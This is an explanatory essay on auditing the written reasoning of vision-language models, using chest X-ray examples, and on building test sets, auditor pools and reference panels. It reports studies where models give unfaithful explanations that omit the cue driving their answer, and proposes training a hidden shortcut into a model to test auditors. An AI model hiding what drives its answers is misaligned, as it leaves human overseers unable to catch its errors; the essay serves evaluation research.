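# How well human experts can audit the reasoning of multimodal models

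## What it means to audit a model's explanation

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is the main kind of multimodal model, which is an AI system that handles more than one type of input. A user can give a VLM a photograph, chart or X-ray and a question about it, and the VLM returns an answer, usually with reasons.

Some VLMs write their reasons after the answer, while others write them step by step before it, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out 13 cm from Pythagoras's theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Working in steps often makes models more accurate, but *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*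 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that on medical image questions it was frequently less accurate than answering directly.

Here, an explanation is the text a model gives as its reasons, whether before or after the answer. An audit is a person's inspection of that text to decide whether it is flawed and, if so, where and how. The auditor has the image, the question, the explanation and the answer, but normally not the model's internal computation or its answers to altered versions of the image.

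Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, give examples of the explanations an expert auditor has to judge. They asked open medical VLMs whether a chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The models were told to answer yes or no and then explain briefly. On one film that showed a collapse, two models answered yes and pointed to the pleural line, the visible edge of the collapsed lung. Two others, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, answered no and wrote that the lungs looked fully inflated. All four explanations read like extracts from a radiology report. Across 432 films labelled as showing a collapse, the two failing models never answered yes. They also missed all 432 in a second collection, where radiologists had outlined the collapse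 by hand.

### One X-ray, three flaws

In an invented case, a patient's right lung has collapsed, and doctors have already inserted a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is visible on the X-ray. The ribs are intact. The question is whether the patient has a collapsed lung, and the right answer is yes. A good explanation would be that the edge of the right lung is visible as a thin line, with no lung markings between that line and the ribs.

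Suppose the answer is still right, but the explanation also mentions a broken rib. Anyone who can read a chest film can see that no rib is broken. This is a visible error, a flaw that an auditor can find by checking the explanation against the image, the question or the rest of the explanation.

Suppose instead that the model writes that the right lung looks darker than the left, and that a darker lung means air has escaped around it. The observation is true, but the inference is bad because the lungs can look the same way if the patient stood slightly turned to the X-ray machine. The model has reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This flaw is also visible in the text, but to recognize it the auditor has to know what else can make a lung look darker, which a closer look at the image will not show. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction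 by dividing chains of thought into perception steps, which make claims about the image, and reasoning steps, which build on those claims. It shows VLMs reaching right answers through steps that the image does not support, and wrong answers after describing the image correctly.

The third flaw is a hidden shortcut, a cue that drives the answer although it is not a valid reason, and that the explanation does not mention. In this example, the explanation is identical to the good one, but the model answered yes because it detected the drain. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapse that has already been diagnosed, so a model that relies on it will do well on patients already in care and badly on those whose collapse nobody has noticed, who are the ones in danger.

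The drain example comes from a real model. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that scores chest films for 14 conditions. Its measure was AUC, the chance that the model scores a random film with the condition above a random film without it (0.5 is guessing). For collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. This gap does not by itself prove that the model used the drain, since the two groups of films may differ in other ways. The classifier also wrote no explanations, so the study does not show an explanation omitting the drain.

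Evidence on multimodal models is thinner. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which six models that match images to text all did better on films with drains. Its own test of one of the six found an AUC gap of only 0.028, using drain labels that the study found to be unreliable. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), which presents a method for finding which visual concepts a model relies on, found a similar cue. A model classifying chest films as normal or abnormal relied heavily on "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. None of these studies measures how often a VLM relies on a drain and then leaves it out of its explanation.

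It is easier to show that VLMs do leave such cues out when the pictures are simpler. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong option. On 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the endorsed wrong colour 44 times. In 40 of those cases, its explanation reported seeing the wrong colour and did not mention the marks. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found across a range of VLMs that explanations mention misleading cues less often when they are in the image than when they are in the text.

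### Right, sound, faithful

The three flaws are easy to confuse because people tend to ask only whether an explanation is good, which combines three separate questions. Is the answer right? Is the reasoning sound, meaning that the observations are true and support the conclusion? Is the explanation faithful? Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the model's answer. A response can fail on any one of these while passing on the other two. The first row below uses a second patient, whose collapse is too small to show on an X-ray and appears only on a later CT scan. The other rows use the patient with the drain.

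| What the model writes | What drove its answer | Answer right? | Reasoning sound? | Explanation faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lungs reach the chest wall and no lung edge is visible. No. | The position of the lung edges | No | Yes | Yes |
| The right lung is darker, so air has escaped around it. Yes. | The darkness | Yes | No | Yes |
| The edge of the right lung stands away from the ribs. Yes. | The drain | Yes | Yes | No |

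Papers use "faithfulness" in different ways. Barez and colleagues count soundness among the marks of a faithful explanation, while granting that a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately (the second row). Uppaal and colleagues use "visual faithfulness" to describe whether a step matches the image. In an audit, the answer, the reasoning and the faithfulness of the explanation are better checked separately, because they need different evidence. Checking the answer takes an outside source of truth, such as the CT scan, while checking the reasoning takes a reader who knows the subject, and checking faithfulness takes information about the model.

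Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful. On their account, a person who rates an explanation is measuring its plausibility, or how convincing it is, whether or not it is faithful or correct. They add that even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to make better decisions with this system, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

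Their argument is convincing in the drain case, but it goes a little too far as a general rule, since some unfaithful explanations contain visible inconsistencies. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16 and then, a few lines later, uses the correct 13 without comment. Balasubramanian and colleagues found VLMs that reasoned towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. An auditor who notices such an inconsistency knows that the written steps do not account for the answer, even if she cannot tell what does.

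Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a cue makes an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a written explanation has to compress what the model did, so an unmentioned cue may show only that the explanation is incomplete. They planted hints in text-only questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, drawing 16 explanations instead of one raised the chance that at least one mentioned it to almost 90% for one model. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts barely helped. The chest drain looks more like the second kind of hint, though they did not test images. A model might also use the drain and the lung edge together, in which case the good explanation is partly faithful. This is a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg also urge. The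 auditor's practical position is much the same either way, because she gets only one explanation and it doesn't mention the drain.

### Who counts as an expert

An "expert" can be someone trained in the subject of the image, in how models fail, or in both. A radiologist will notice when a model describes a broken rib that isn't there or draws a bad inference from a darker lung. A machine-learning researcher with no medical training may miss both errors, but is more likely to ask what else in the image correlates with the diagnosis.

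Finding the drain took both kinds of knowledge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe how a board-certified radiologist reviewed the classifier's false positives and false negatives and noticed that collapsed lungs without drains were very common among the cases it had missed. He had to recognise a drain and know that it is a treatment, and he also had to be looking for a pattern in a model's mistakes. He was reading a large set of errors, and no single film would have shown him the problem. The researchers also warn that this kind of review depends on what the particular reviewer happens to recognise, and that it may miss rare but serious failures.

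### Agreement, trust and detection

Studies of model explanations often report whether readers agreed with the model or trusted it, but neither agreement nor trust shows whether they could find its errors. A radiologist may see on the film that a lung has collapsed and so agree with the model without reading its explanation.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured all three separately. They recruited 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so these were not experts. Each worker saw one image with a short social scenario, a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable, and a chain of thought based on one by the VLM GPT-4V. Some chains had no errors, while in others the researchers had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their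 agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

Workers flagged 69% of the reasoning chains with contradictions, 66% of those with invented details and 39% of those with omissions, along with 15.5% of those without errors. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82). Both were lower among workers who reported an error, but this link was much weaker (−0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust) and doesn't show which came first. Agreement may make people careless, or finding an error may make them less likely to accept the verdict. The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident wording lowered detection but barely changed agreement or trust, so a survey of trust would have missed the drop in detection.

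Moral judgements are very different from radiology, so the percentages should not be applied to doctors, though the separation of the three measurements probably holds for them too.

### People as the safeguard

Lawmakers and researchers already rely on people to catch models' mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch.

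US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, under conditions that the Food and Drug Administration explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, as the law firm McDermott notes in *FDA loosens the reins*, is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so a VLM that reads X-rays does not qualify even if it shows its reasons.

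Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. They estimate that 21.7% make a central claim that depends on the chain of thought being a true account of a model's reasoning. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

We can measure how well the human safeguard works by counting how many flawed explanations people flag and how many clean ones they flag by mistake. In the drain case, if the hidden shortcut is the only flaw, the auditor sees the same image, question, explanation and answer as she would if the model had really used the edge of the lung. She will therefore flag the flawed explanation as often as the clean one, however good a radiologist she is.

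## Building a set of explanations whose flaws are known

To measure how many flaws auditors catch, a test builder must know beforehand where the flaws are. The builder can plant errors in sound explanations, have people label errors that a model made on its own, or train a model to use a shortcut. Planting errors gives the most certainty about where the flaws are, but the errors are artificial. A model's own errors are more realistic, though people may label them incorrectly. Hidden shortcuts have to be trained into the model because editing an explanation doesn't change how the model reached its answer.

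Whatever the source of the flaws, the set also needs clean controls, which are explanations that someone has checked and found free of flaws. An auditor who flags every explanation will catch every flaw, and only the controls show that she isn't telling flawed explanations from sound ones. The controls need as much checking as the flawed explanations. If 6 of 60 controls contain an overlooked error, an auditor who correctly flags only those six will be given a false-alarm rate of 10% when it should be zero.

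### Planting an error

A person who plants an error in an explanation knows what the error is because she made the change and kept the original. Here is how she would do this for the patient with the collapsed lung and the chest drain.

1. Write a clean chain of thought, or select one from a model's output. Selected chains keep the model's habits of phrasing, so they are usually better. Suppose this one reads: "The ribs are intact. The edge of the right lung is visible as a thin line, with no lung markings beyond it. Air has therefore collected around the right lung. Yes."

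2. Verify it. Readers who know the subject check each statement against the film, and check the answer against something other than the film, such as a CT scan.

3. Make one local edit. Changing "The ribs are intact" to "One rib is broken" plants a false observation. Replacing the second sentence with "The right lung looks darker than the left" plants a bad inference.

4. Check that the intended flaw is present and that no other is. Changing "right" to "left" in the second sentence looks like one false observation, but it also contradicts the third sentence, so an auditor could catch it without looking at the film. A reader who does not know about the edit should list every flaw she finds, and any real flaw beyond the planted one disqualifies the item. If she misses the planted one, the builder shows her the edit and asks whether it is a flaw. Dropping every item that she missed would leave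 only the easy ones.

5. Check that length, tone and style do not give the edit away. An omission shortens the text, and a person editing a model's prose may drop its usual hedges. Tone needs the same care, because confident wording lowered detection in the study by Park and colleagues. The builder can compare word counts and hedges, and make a harmless change to each clean control so that every item has had some editing.

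Another check for give-aways is to show people with no medical training the text without the image and ask them which items contain an error. They should do no better than guessing on false observations, such as a rib fracture when the ribs are intact, because only the image shows the error. The check doesn't apply to contradictions, which anyone can find in the text.

The clean and edited versions of a chain make a good pair because they share the image, the question and most of the wording. Each auditor should see only one version, because anyone who sees both could find the change by comparing them.

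People may catch planted errors at a different rate than real ones. The builder chooses which errors to plant and how often, and a local edit leaves the rest of the chain unchanged. A model that misreads an image, by contrast, may carry the mistake through several later steps. That could make the error easier to catch, because it appears in more places, or harder, because the steps are consistent with each other. To test whether the rates differ, a builder can include some natural errors of the same kind and compare the two hit rates.

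### Labelling the errors that models make

Natural errors are the ones auditors will meet in practice, so results on them apply best to real audits, at least those of similar models and images. However, someone has to find the errors before auditors can be tested on them.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal and colleagues labelled each step in a chain as perception or reasoning, then labelled whether each perception step matched the image. Two of the researchers did this by hand for 300 chains from ThinkLite-VL, a small VLM, on maths, science and general academic questions. The chains had 5.7 steps on average, of which one annotator counted 3.2 as perception and the other 3.4. Both counted an average of 0.6 perception steps per chain that misdescribed the image, and one chain had eight.

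They recorded only these counts, without marking which steps were wrong. In one example, a model has to identify which of two solutions contains more solute. It writes that solution A has 5 particles and solution B has 4, and chooses A. The completed form records two perception steps and one error, but not which particle count is wrong. Two annotators could both write "1" with different sentences in mind. The error counts are enough to estimate how often a model errs, but an audit test also needs the location of each error, because a perfect audit flags each flaw for the right reason.

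Uppaal and colleagues then used other VLMs as judges to label chains automatically. The best of them, Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed closely with the two people on how many steps described the image (an intraclass correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on how many of those descriptions were wrong was lower, at 0.69 overall and 0.56 on the school-science questions. The researchers treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable. For an audit test, I would want people to confirm the labels, because the test depends on knowing which descriptions are wrong, and the judge is weakest there.

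The labels also depend on rules that the builder has to set first. Under the labelling instructions, any misdescription of the image is an error. The instructions for a later part of the same study, which finds and repairs errors, exclude minor details that don't bear on the question. An invented broken rib is therefore an error under the first set but might not be under the second. Neither set covers the darker lung, because that mistake is a bad inference, and reasoning steps aren't labelled.

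Labellers can only label the errors they notice, so explanations whose errors they miss enter the set as clean controls. Auditors with similar training will probably miss the same errors, which makes their measured hit rate higher than their true one. To avoid this, the labels need to come from a source that does not depend on anyone spotting the error.

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) get such a source by editing the images instead of the text. They made 3,000 pairs of pictures from everyday photographs. The second picture in each pair differs from the first by one to five changes, each of which recolours, moves or removes an object. A language model planned the changes and editing software made them. Human annotators then inspected every pair, rejected those with visible traces of editing and listed the differences. Because the rest of the picture is meant to stay identical,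 any difference a model reports that is not on the list is an error.

The models made the errors themselves. Each of 12 models first gave a number of differences, then had to describe that many. GPT-4o compared the descriptions with the list. On pairs with several differences, the share of described differences that were real ranged from 23.4% for MiniCPM-V-2.6 to 58.3% for GLM-4.5V. GPT-4o, which was also one of the 12 models, scored 39.3%. Lv and colleagues call this measure faithfulness, meaning how well the descriptions match the images.

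The procedure probably produces more errors than ordinary use would. A model that wrongly counts three differences is then told that there are three, so it has to find a third that doesn't exist. Spotting differences between photographs is also very different from reading an X-ray, for which nobody has a complete list of what is there. Still, a builder could give these descriptions to human auditors and score the auditors' judgments against the list of edits.

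### Training a shortcut into a model

To build a hidden shortcut, a researcher could train a VLM on chest X-rays in which every collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy lung does. The model could then learn to rely on the drain instead of the lung edge. Knowing the training data isn't enough to establish what the model used on a particular X-ray, so the researcher has to check, for instance by erasing the drain and asking the model again whether the lung is collapsed. If the answer changes from yes to no while the lung edge is still visible, the original answer depended on the drain.

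She also has to read the explanation. If the model cites the drain as evidence that the lung has collapsed, the shortcut is visible and the item belongs with the bad inferences. A second model, trained on X-rays where drains are equally common with and without a collapse, can supply the clean controls if its answers pass the same check.

The model wrote these explanations itself, so they are more realistic than edited ones, but the shortcut is less realistic. In ordinary hospital data, some collapsed lungs have no drain, so a model might use the drain and the lung edge together. A shortcut trained in on purpose will tend to be stronger and more regular, so auditors who look across many cases should spot it more easily. Their failure to spot it would therefore be more informative than their success.

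Hidden shortcuts need a separate score. If 20 of the 60 flaws in a test are shortcuts that leave no trace in the explanation, an auditor who catches all 40 visible errors and never flags without a reason has a hit rate of 67%. That score would make her look careless even though she caught every error she could have seen.

### Combining right and wrong answers with sound and flawed reasoning

For visible errors, the set should pair both right and wrong answers with both sound and flawed reasoning. A set of 120 items would have 30 of each of the four combinations. The auditors' job is to flag flawed reasoning. Each item comes with the confirmed diagnosis, so they know which answers are right.

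Two hypothetical auditors can be compared by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed reasoning chains they flag and the share of sound ones they pass. Chance is 50%. The answer checker flags every item with a wrong answer and never reads the reasoning. The reader ignores the answer, flags 70% of the flawed chains and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| Items in the set | Answer checker: hits, false alarms, balanced accuracy | Reader: hits, false alarms, balanced accuracy |
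|---|---|---|
| All four cells (120 items) | 50%, 50%, 50% | 70%, 10%, 80% |
| No right answers with flawed reasoning (90 items) | 100%, 50%, 75% | 70%, 10%, 80% |
| Only right with sound and wrong with flawed (60 items) | 100%, 0%, 100% | 70%, 10%, 80% |

An auditor who checks only the answers will flag every wrong one. When the set includes right and wrong answers, each with both sound and flawed reasoning, she flags 60 items, of which 30 have flawed reasoning, so she does no better than chance. If the right answers with flawed reasoning are removed, every remaining flaw comes with a wrong answer. She then catches every flaw without reading the reasoning, and the hit rate measures only whether people can check an answer. Her only errors are the wrong answers with sound reasoning, which she flags by mistake. If those are removed too, she gets a perfect score and beats the person who is auditing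 the reasoning.

Some combinations of answer and reasoning are harder to get than others. The builder can get right answers with flawed reasoning by planting flaws, and Uppaal and colleagues found natural examples. Wrong answers with sound reasoning arise only where the image doesn't settle the question, as with a collapse too small to show on an X-ray. In a geometry problem, true observations and valid steps lead to the right answer, so this combination doesn't occur. Uppaal and colleagues show a chain that describes its image accurately but reaches a wrong answer through a mistake in reasoning, so it belongs with the flawed chains. Where there are no wrong answers with sound reasoning, the builder can score the items with right answers separately. The answer checker flags none of those, so it scores 50% again.

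### How many of the items should be flawed

Half of the 120 items have flawed reasoning. This split is efficient because the hit rate is measured on the flawed items and the false-alarm rate on the clean ones. If only one explanation in 50 were flawed, an auditor would have to read 3,000 to see 60 flawed ones.

The drawback is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, an effect psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had untrained people search for tools in cluttered pictures drawn to resemble X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

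Experts show the same pattern. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal screening work of 14 breast radiologists who had agreed to take part. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so that only about 1% of the films the radiologists read showed cancer. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, at a cancer rate of 50%.

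The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers in the session found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, although that difference could be chance. On these figures, balanced accuracy was about 75% in the clinic and 80% in the session, so a single summary score would obscure much of the difference in misses.

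The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real, which would make them miss fewer cancers in the clinic. That seems right, but fatigue and interruptions could explain part of the gap.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes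 the missed targets to drifting attention.

It is less clear that auditors of explanations would behave the same way. They search an image, but they also decide whether reasoning is bad enough to count as flawed, which is classification. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which rarity had the opposite effect when people got no feedback. As examples of a category became rare, people broadened the category to include milder cases. An auditor who rarely sees a real flaw might similarly start flagging clumsy wording.

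Feedback after each item enlarged the low-prevalence effect in the pooled studies, so a test should not give auditors this feedback unless they would get it in their real work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these bursts also raised false alarms. A session in which half the explanations are flawed could therefore change how people perform in a later one in which flaws are rare.

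How often flaws occur in practice depends on the model and the images. Claude 4 Sonnet classified 8.4% of ThinkLite-VL's perception steps on one benchmark, and 22.0% on another, as misdescribing the image. A set in which half the explanations are flawed may be fairly close to what auditors of such a model would see, but it would be a poor guide to how well they would audit a model that rarely errs. To test that case too, a builder can keep the half-flawed set as the main test and also plant a few flaws in the auditors' ordinary work over several months. Evans and colleagues suggest the same method as a routine check on radiologists.

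## Choosing the auditors and the reference panel

An audit test needs auditors to take it and a reference panel to decide the correct verdict on explanations whose flaws occurred naturally. Nobody should be in both groups, because that person would help decide the answers used to grade their own test.

Suppose a study treats the majority verdict of three experts as the truth, and each expert gives the right yes/no verdict on 80% of items and makes mistakes independently of the others. Each of the three then matches the majority on 84% of items, while an equally accurate auditor from outside the panel matches it on only 74%. The outside auditor scores below 80% because the panel is sometimes wrong, and the panel's errors would lower a perfect auditor's score too.

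*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* kept its reference panel separate from the readers it compared with an algorithm. Three specialist chest radiologists set the reference on 420 films, and nine other radiologists, three of them still in training, read the same films. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, which tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs, instead accepted a verdict as true wherever the software and the original radiology report agreed. Any clot that both missed was therefore counted as a correct "no clot".

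The panel's role depends on where the flaws came from. It decides every verdict on natural errors, but the verdict on a planted error is known from the edit, so the panel only checks that the flaw is real, that it is the only one and that an auditor could find it. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* divides the work similarly. Radiologists first used CT scans to establish whether an abnormality was present, then judged separately whether a reader could reasonably identify it on the X-ray. It would be unfair to expect an auditor to know whether a rib is broken if the heart hides it on the X-ray. The panel has little to add for hidden shortcuts, since the evidence comes from altering the image and running the model again.

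### Who takes the test

The choice of auditors depends on whose performance the builder wants to measure. A test of the safeguard in a hospital needs the radiologists who would read the explanations there. Trainees are easier to recruit, and in many hospitals they would be among the readers. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected spoken reasoning about chest films from 501 doctors, with 2 to 36 readers per film. They admitted anyone from the second postgraduate year of a radiology residency upwards, and 222 of the 501 were fully qualified staff.

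People who know how models fail are worth testing separately, since they may look for different things. Crowd workers can judge contradictions and everyday photographs, but few could tell whether a rib is broken. Builders who mix these groups in a test should report each group's results separately, because an average would depend on how many people they recruited from each.

All auditors need the same written definition of a flaw and a few practice items with feedback. The practice set should include explanations without flaws and every kind of visible flaw that appears in the test, but no test items.

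Projects that collect labels often use practice items to screen annotators. *OMIBench (2026)*, a set of olympiad-level problems for VLMs, admitted only annotators who matched expert answers on at least 80% of 30 practice items. *RECAP (2026)*, whose annotators ranked VLM chains of thought, had a five-sample entry test and a rule for excluding anyone who later agreed too little with the others. Such screening makes sense when the aim is good labels, and a builder can choose members of the reference panel the same way. But screening the auditors removes people whose mistakes the test should count. If half the recruits judge 70% of items correctly and the other half 90%, a bar of 24 out of 30 would admit about 16% of the weaker half and 97% of the stronger, raising the group's average accuracy from 80% to 87%. It is safer to check only that auditors have understood the instructions, and to report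 how many did not.

Time limits raise a similar problem, because an audit with a tight limit tests speed as well as skill. Any limit should match the time auditors would have at work. In Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors spent a median of 5.3 minutes on each reading. For *VisualPRM (2025)*, 13 people with university degrees spent three days judging every step of 2,866 VLM solutions, or about six and a half minutes per solution if they worked eight-hour days. *MM-THEBench (2026)* let people checking VLM reasoning mark a question as "Too Complex", but only after five minutes. At five minutes each, the 120 items described earlier would take ten hours, so auditors need several sessions.

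The builder also has to decide whether auditors see the correct answer. *VisualPRM* and *OMIBench* showed it, while *RECAP* hid it and told annotators not to judge a chain's grounding in the image by its final answer. Auditors who see the confirmed diagnosis, as in the 120-item set, don't have to solve the case before judging the reasoning, but they wouldn't have the diagnosis in a real audit. A builder can measure auditing with and without it by asking for a verdict, then revealing the diagnosis and asking again. The first verdict has to stay on record, or auditors will revise it to fit the diagnosis.

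### How the panel reaches a verdict

The panel starts from written criteria, which should state whether a false but irrelevant detail counts as a flaw and how weak an inference must be to count as one, since readers often disagree about which steps matter. Even specialists can apply different rules without realising it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs of the back of the eye for damage from diabetes. For one condition, some of the specialists counted deposits up to twice as far from the centre of the retina as the protocol allowed. They resolved the discrepancy only when they met to settle their disagreements.

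Each member then judges every item alone, recording a verdict, the faulty sentence and the reason. Two members who flag different sentences disagree, even if their verdicts match. When members miss items, a majority vote becomes unreliable. In *DynaPix (2026)*, a test of whether VLMs can predict what happens next in a video, three people were meant to vote on 59 items. All three saw only 19, only two saw another 30, and only one saw the remaining 10, so the majority vote was sometimes a tie and sometimes one person's opinion.

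Panel members discuss the cases they disagree on. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), radiologists did this anonymously, in writing and over the web, so that a dominant colleague could not sway the rest. Two separate panels of three read about 1,100 chest films for six findings and settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds.

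Some disagreements will remain. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy (2018)* had two specialists regrade an image up to three times and then referred any remaining disagreement to a senior specialist. This always produces a verdict, but the verdict on the hardest items is one person's opinion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing (2026)*, a study of whether models depend on their chains of thought, settled ties on 12 of 499 items in favour of the label it already used. The effect was small and the paper discloses it, but a tie-break should not favour the result the researchers expect.

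It is better to have the panel label such items "undecidable" before it sees any auditor's verdicts, then to leave them out of the main score and report them separately. Experts look much worse on disputed cases. *Closing the AI generalization gap* (Rikhye et al., 2024) checked whether dermatologists' top three diagnoses included the reference one. On cases from clinics, the dermatologists scored 0.92 where the panel was unanimous, 0.75 where two of three agreed and 0.62 where all three differed. Disputed cases are probably harder, but their reference diagnoses are also less reliable, and these figures can't separate the two effects. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference is uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random.

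Removing undecidable items makes the test easier, so the number of them matters too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations (2025)* recommends measures that keep the uncertainty, so that a two-to-one vote does not count the same as a unanimous one.

### Voting, discussion and weighting

A majority vote improves on a single expert if the panel's members are usually right and make different mistakes. With three experts who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are (0.8³ = 51.2%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), which adds up to 89.6%. With five such experts, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

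Shared mistakes reduce this gain. Suppose that every expert makes the same mistake on 10% of items, perhaps because they all learned the same rule of thumb. On the remaining items they err independently, and each expert is right on 80% of all items.

| Panel | Independent mistakes | Same mistake on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Majority of three | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of five | 94.2% | 89.0% |

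No panel of this second kind can exceed 90%, however many members it has. Making the panel more varied can help more than making it larger. *AudioProcessBench (2026)* used two AI models to label errors in reasoning about sound, and chose models with different architectures so that they would be less likely to share a systematic mistake. A human panel can draw its members from different hospitals and training programmes for the same reason.

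Letting auditors mark items undecidable also makes the remaining verdicts more reliable. In *Ran Score (2026)*, six radiologists labeled reports independently, and at least four had to agree. If each were right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, such a panel would be right on 90.1% of items, wrong on 1.7% and split three-three on 8.2%. More than 98% of the verdicts it reached would be correct.

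Discussion can help a panel find flaws that most of its members missed. In Krause and colleagues' study, three specialists each caught between 74% and 82% of the images that they later agreed showed at least moderate disease. Their majority vote caught 88%, and they identified the other 12% only through discussion. The 88% is about what we would expect if the specialists' misses were independent, which would give 87% to 89%. However, the specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed. If all three made the same mistake, it became part of the reference, so the study could not detect shared mistakes, the kind that limit a panel most.

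Duggan and colleagues compared ways of combining opinions by measuring how well their two panels agreed with each other. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Present if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
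| Fluid in the lung tissue | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are easy to miss but easy to confirm once seen, so when one reader pointed to a fracture, the others usually accepted it. False observations in an explanation are probably similar, and one member's flag should be enough to make the whole panel look again. Judgments about fluid depend more on where readers set the threshold, and discussion helped with those too. It did not help with nodules, partly because one panel more often gave a hedged conclusion. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. On one film, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions.

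A third approach gives more weight to better experts. Suppose one expert is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, all independently. Their majority is right 88.9% of the time, so the builder would do better to follow the first expert alone, if the builder knew who she was. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. *DAiSEE (2016)*, a video dataset labelled with this method, describes how it works. The method first estimates the most likely label for each item from the votes, then measures how often each person departs from those labels. It uses these error rates to re-estimate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

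*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories (2026)* compared Dawid and Skene's model with majority vote on simulated data, with three, five or seven votes per item. The model recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote did. Its lead fell to about three points when the simulation contained no adversarial annotators, and rose to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they marked false positives.

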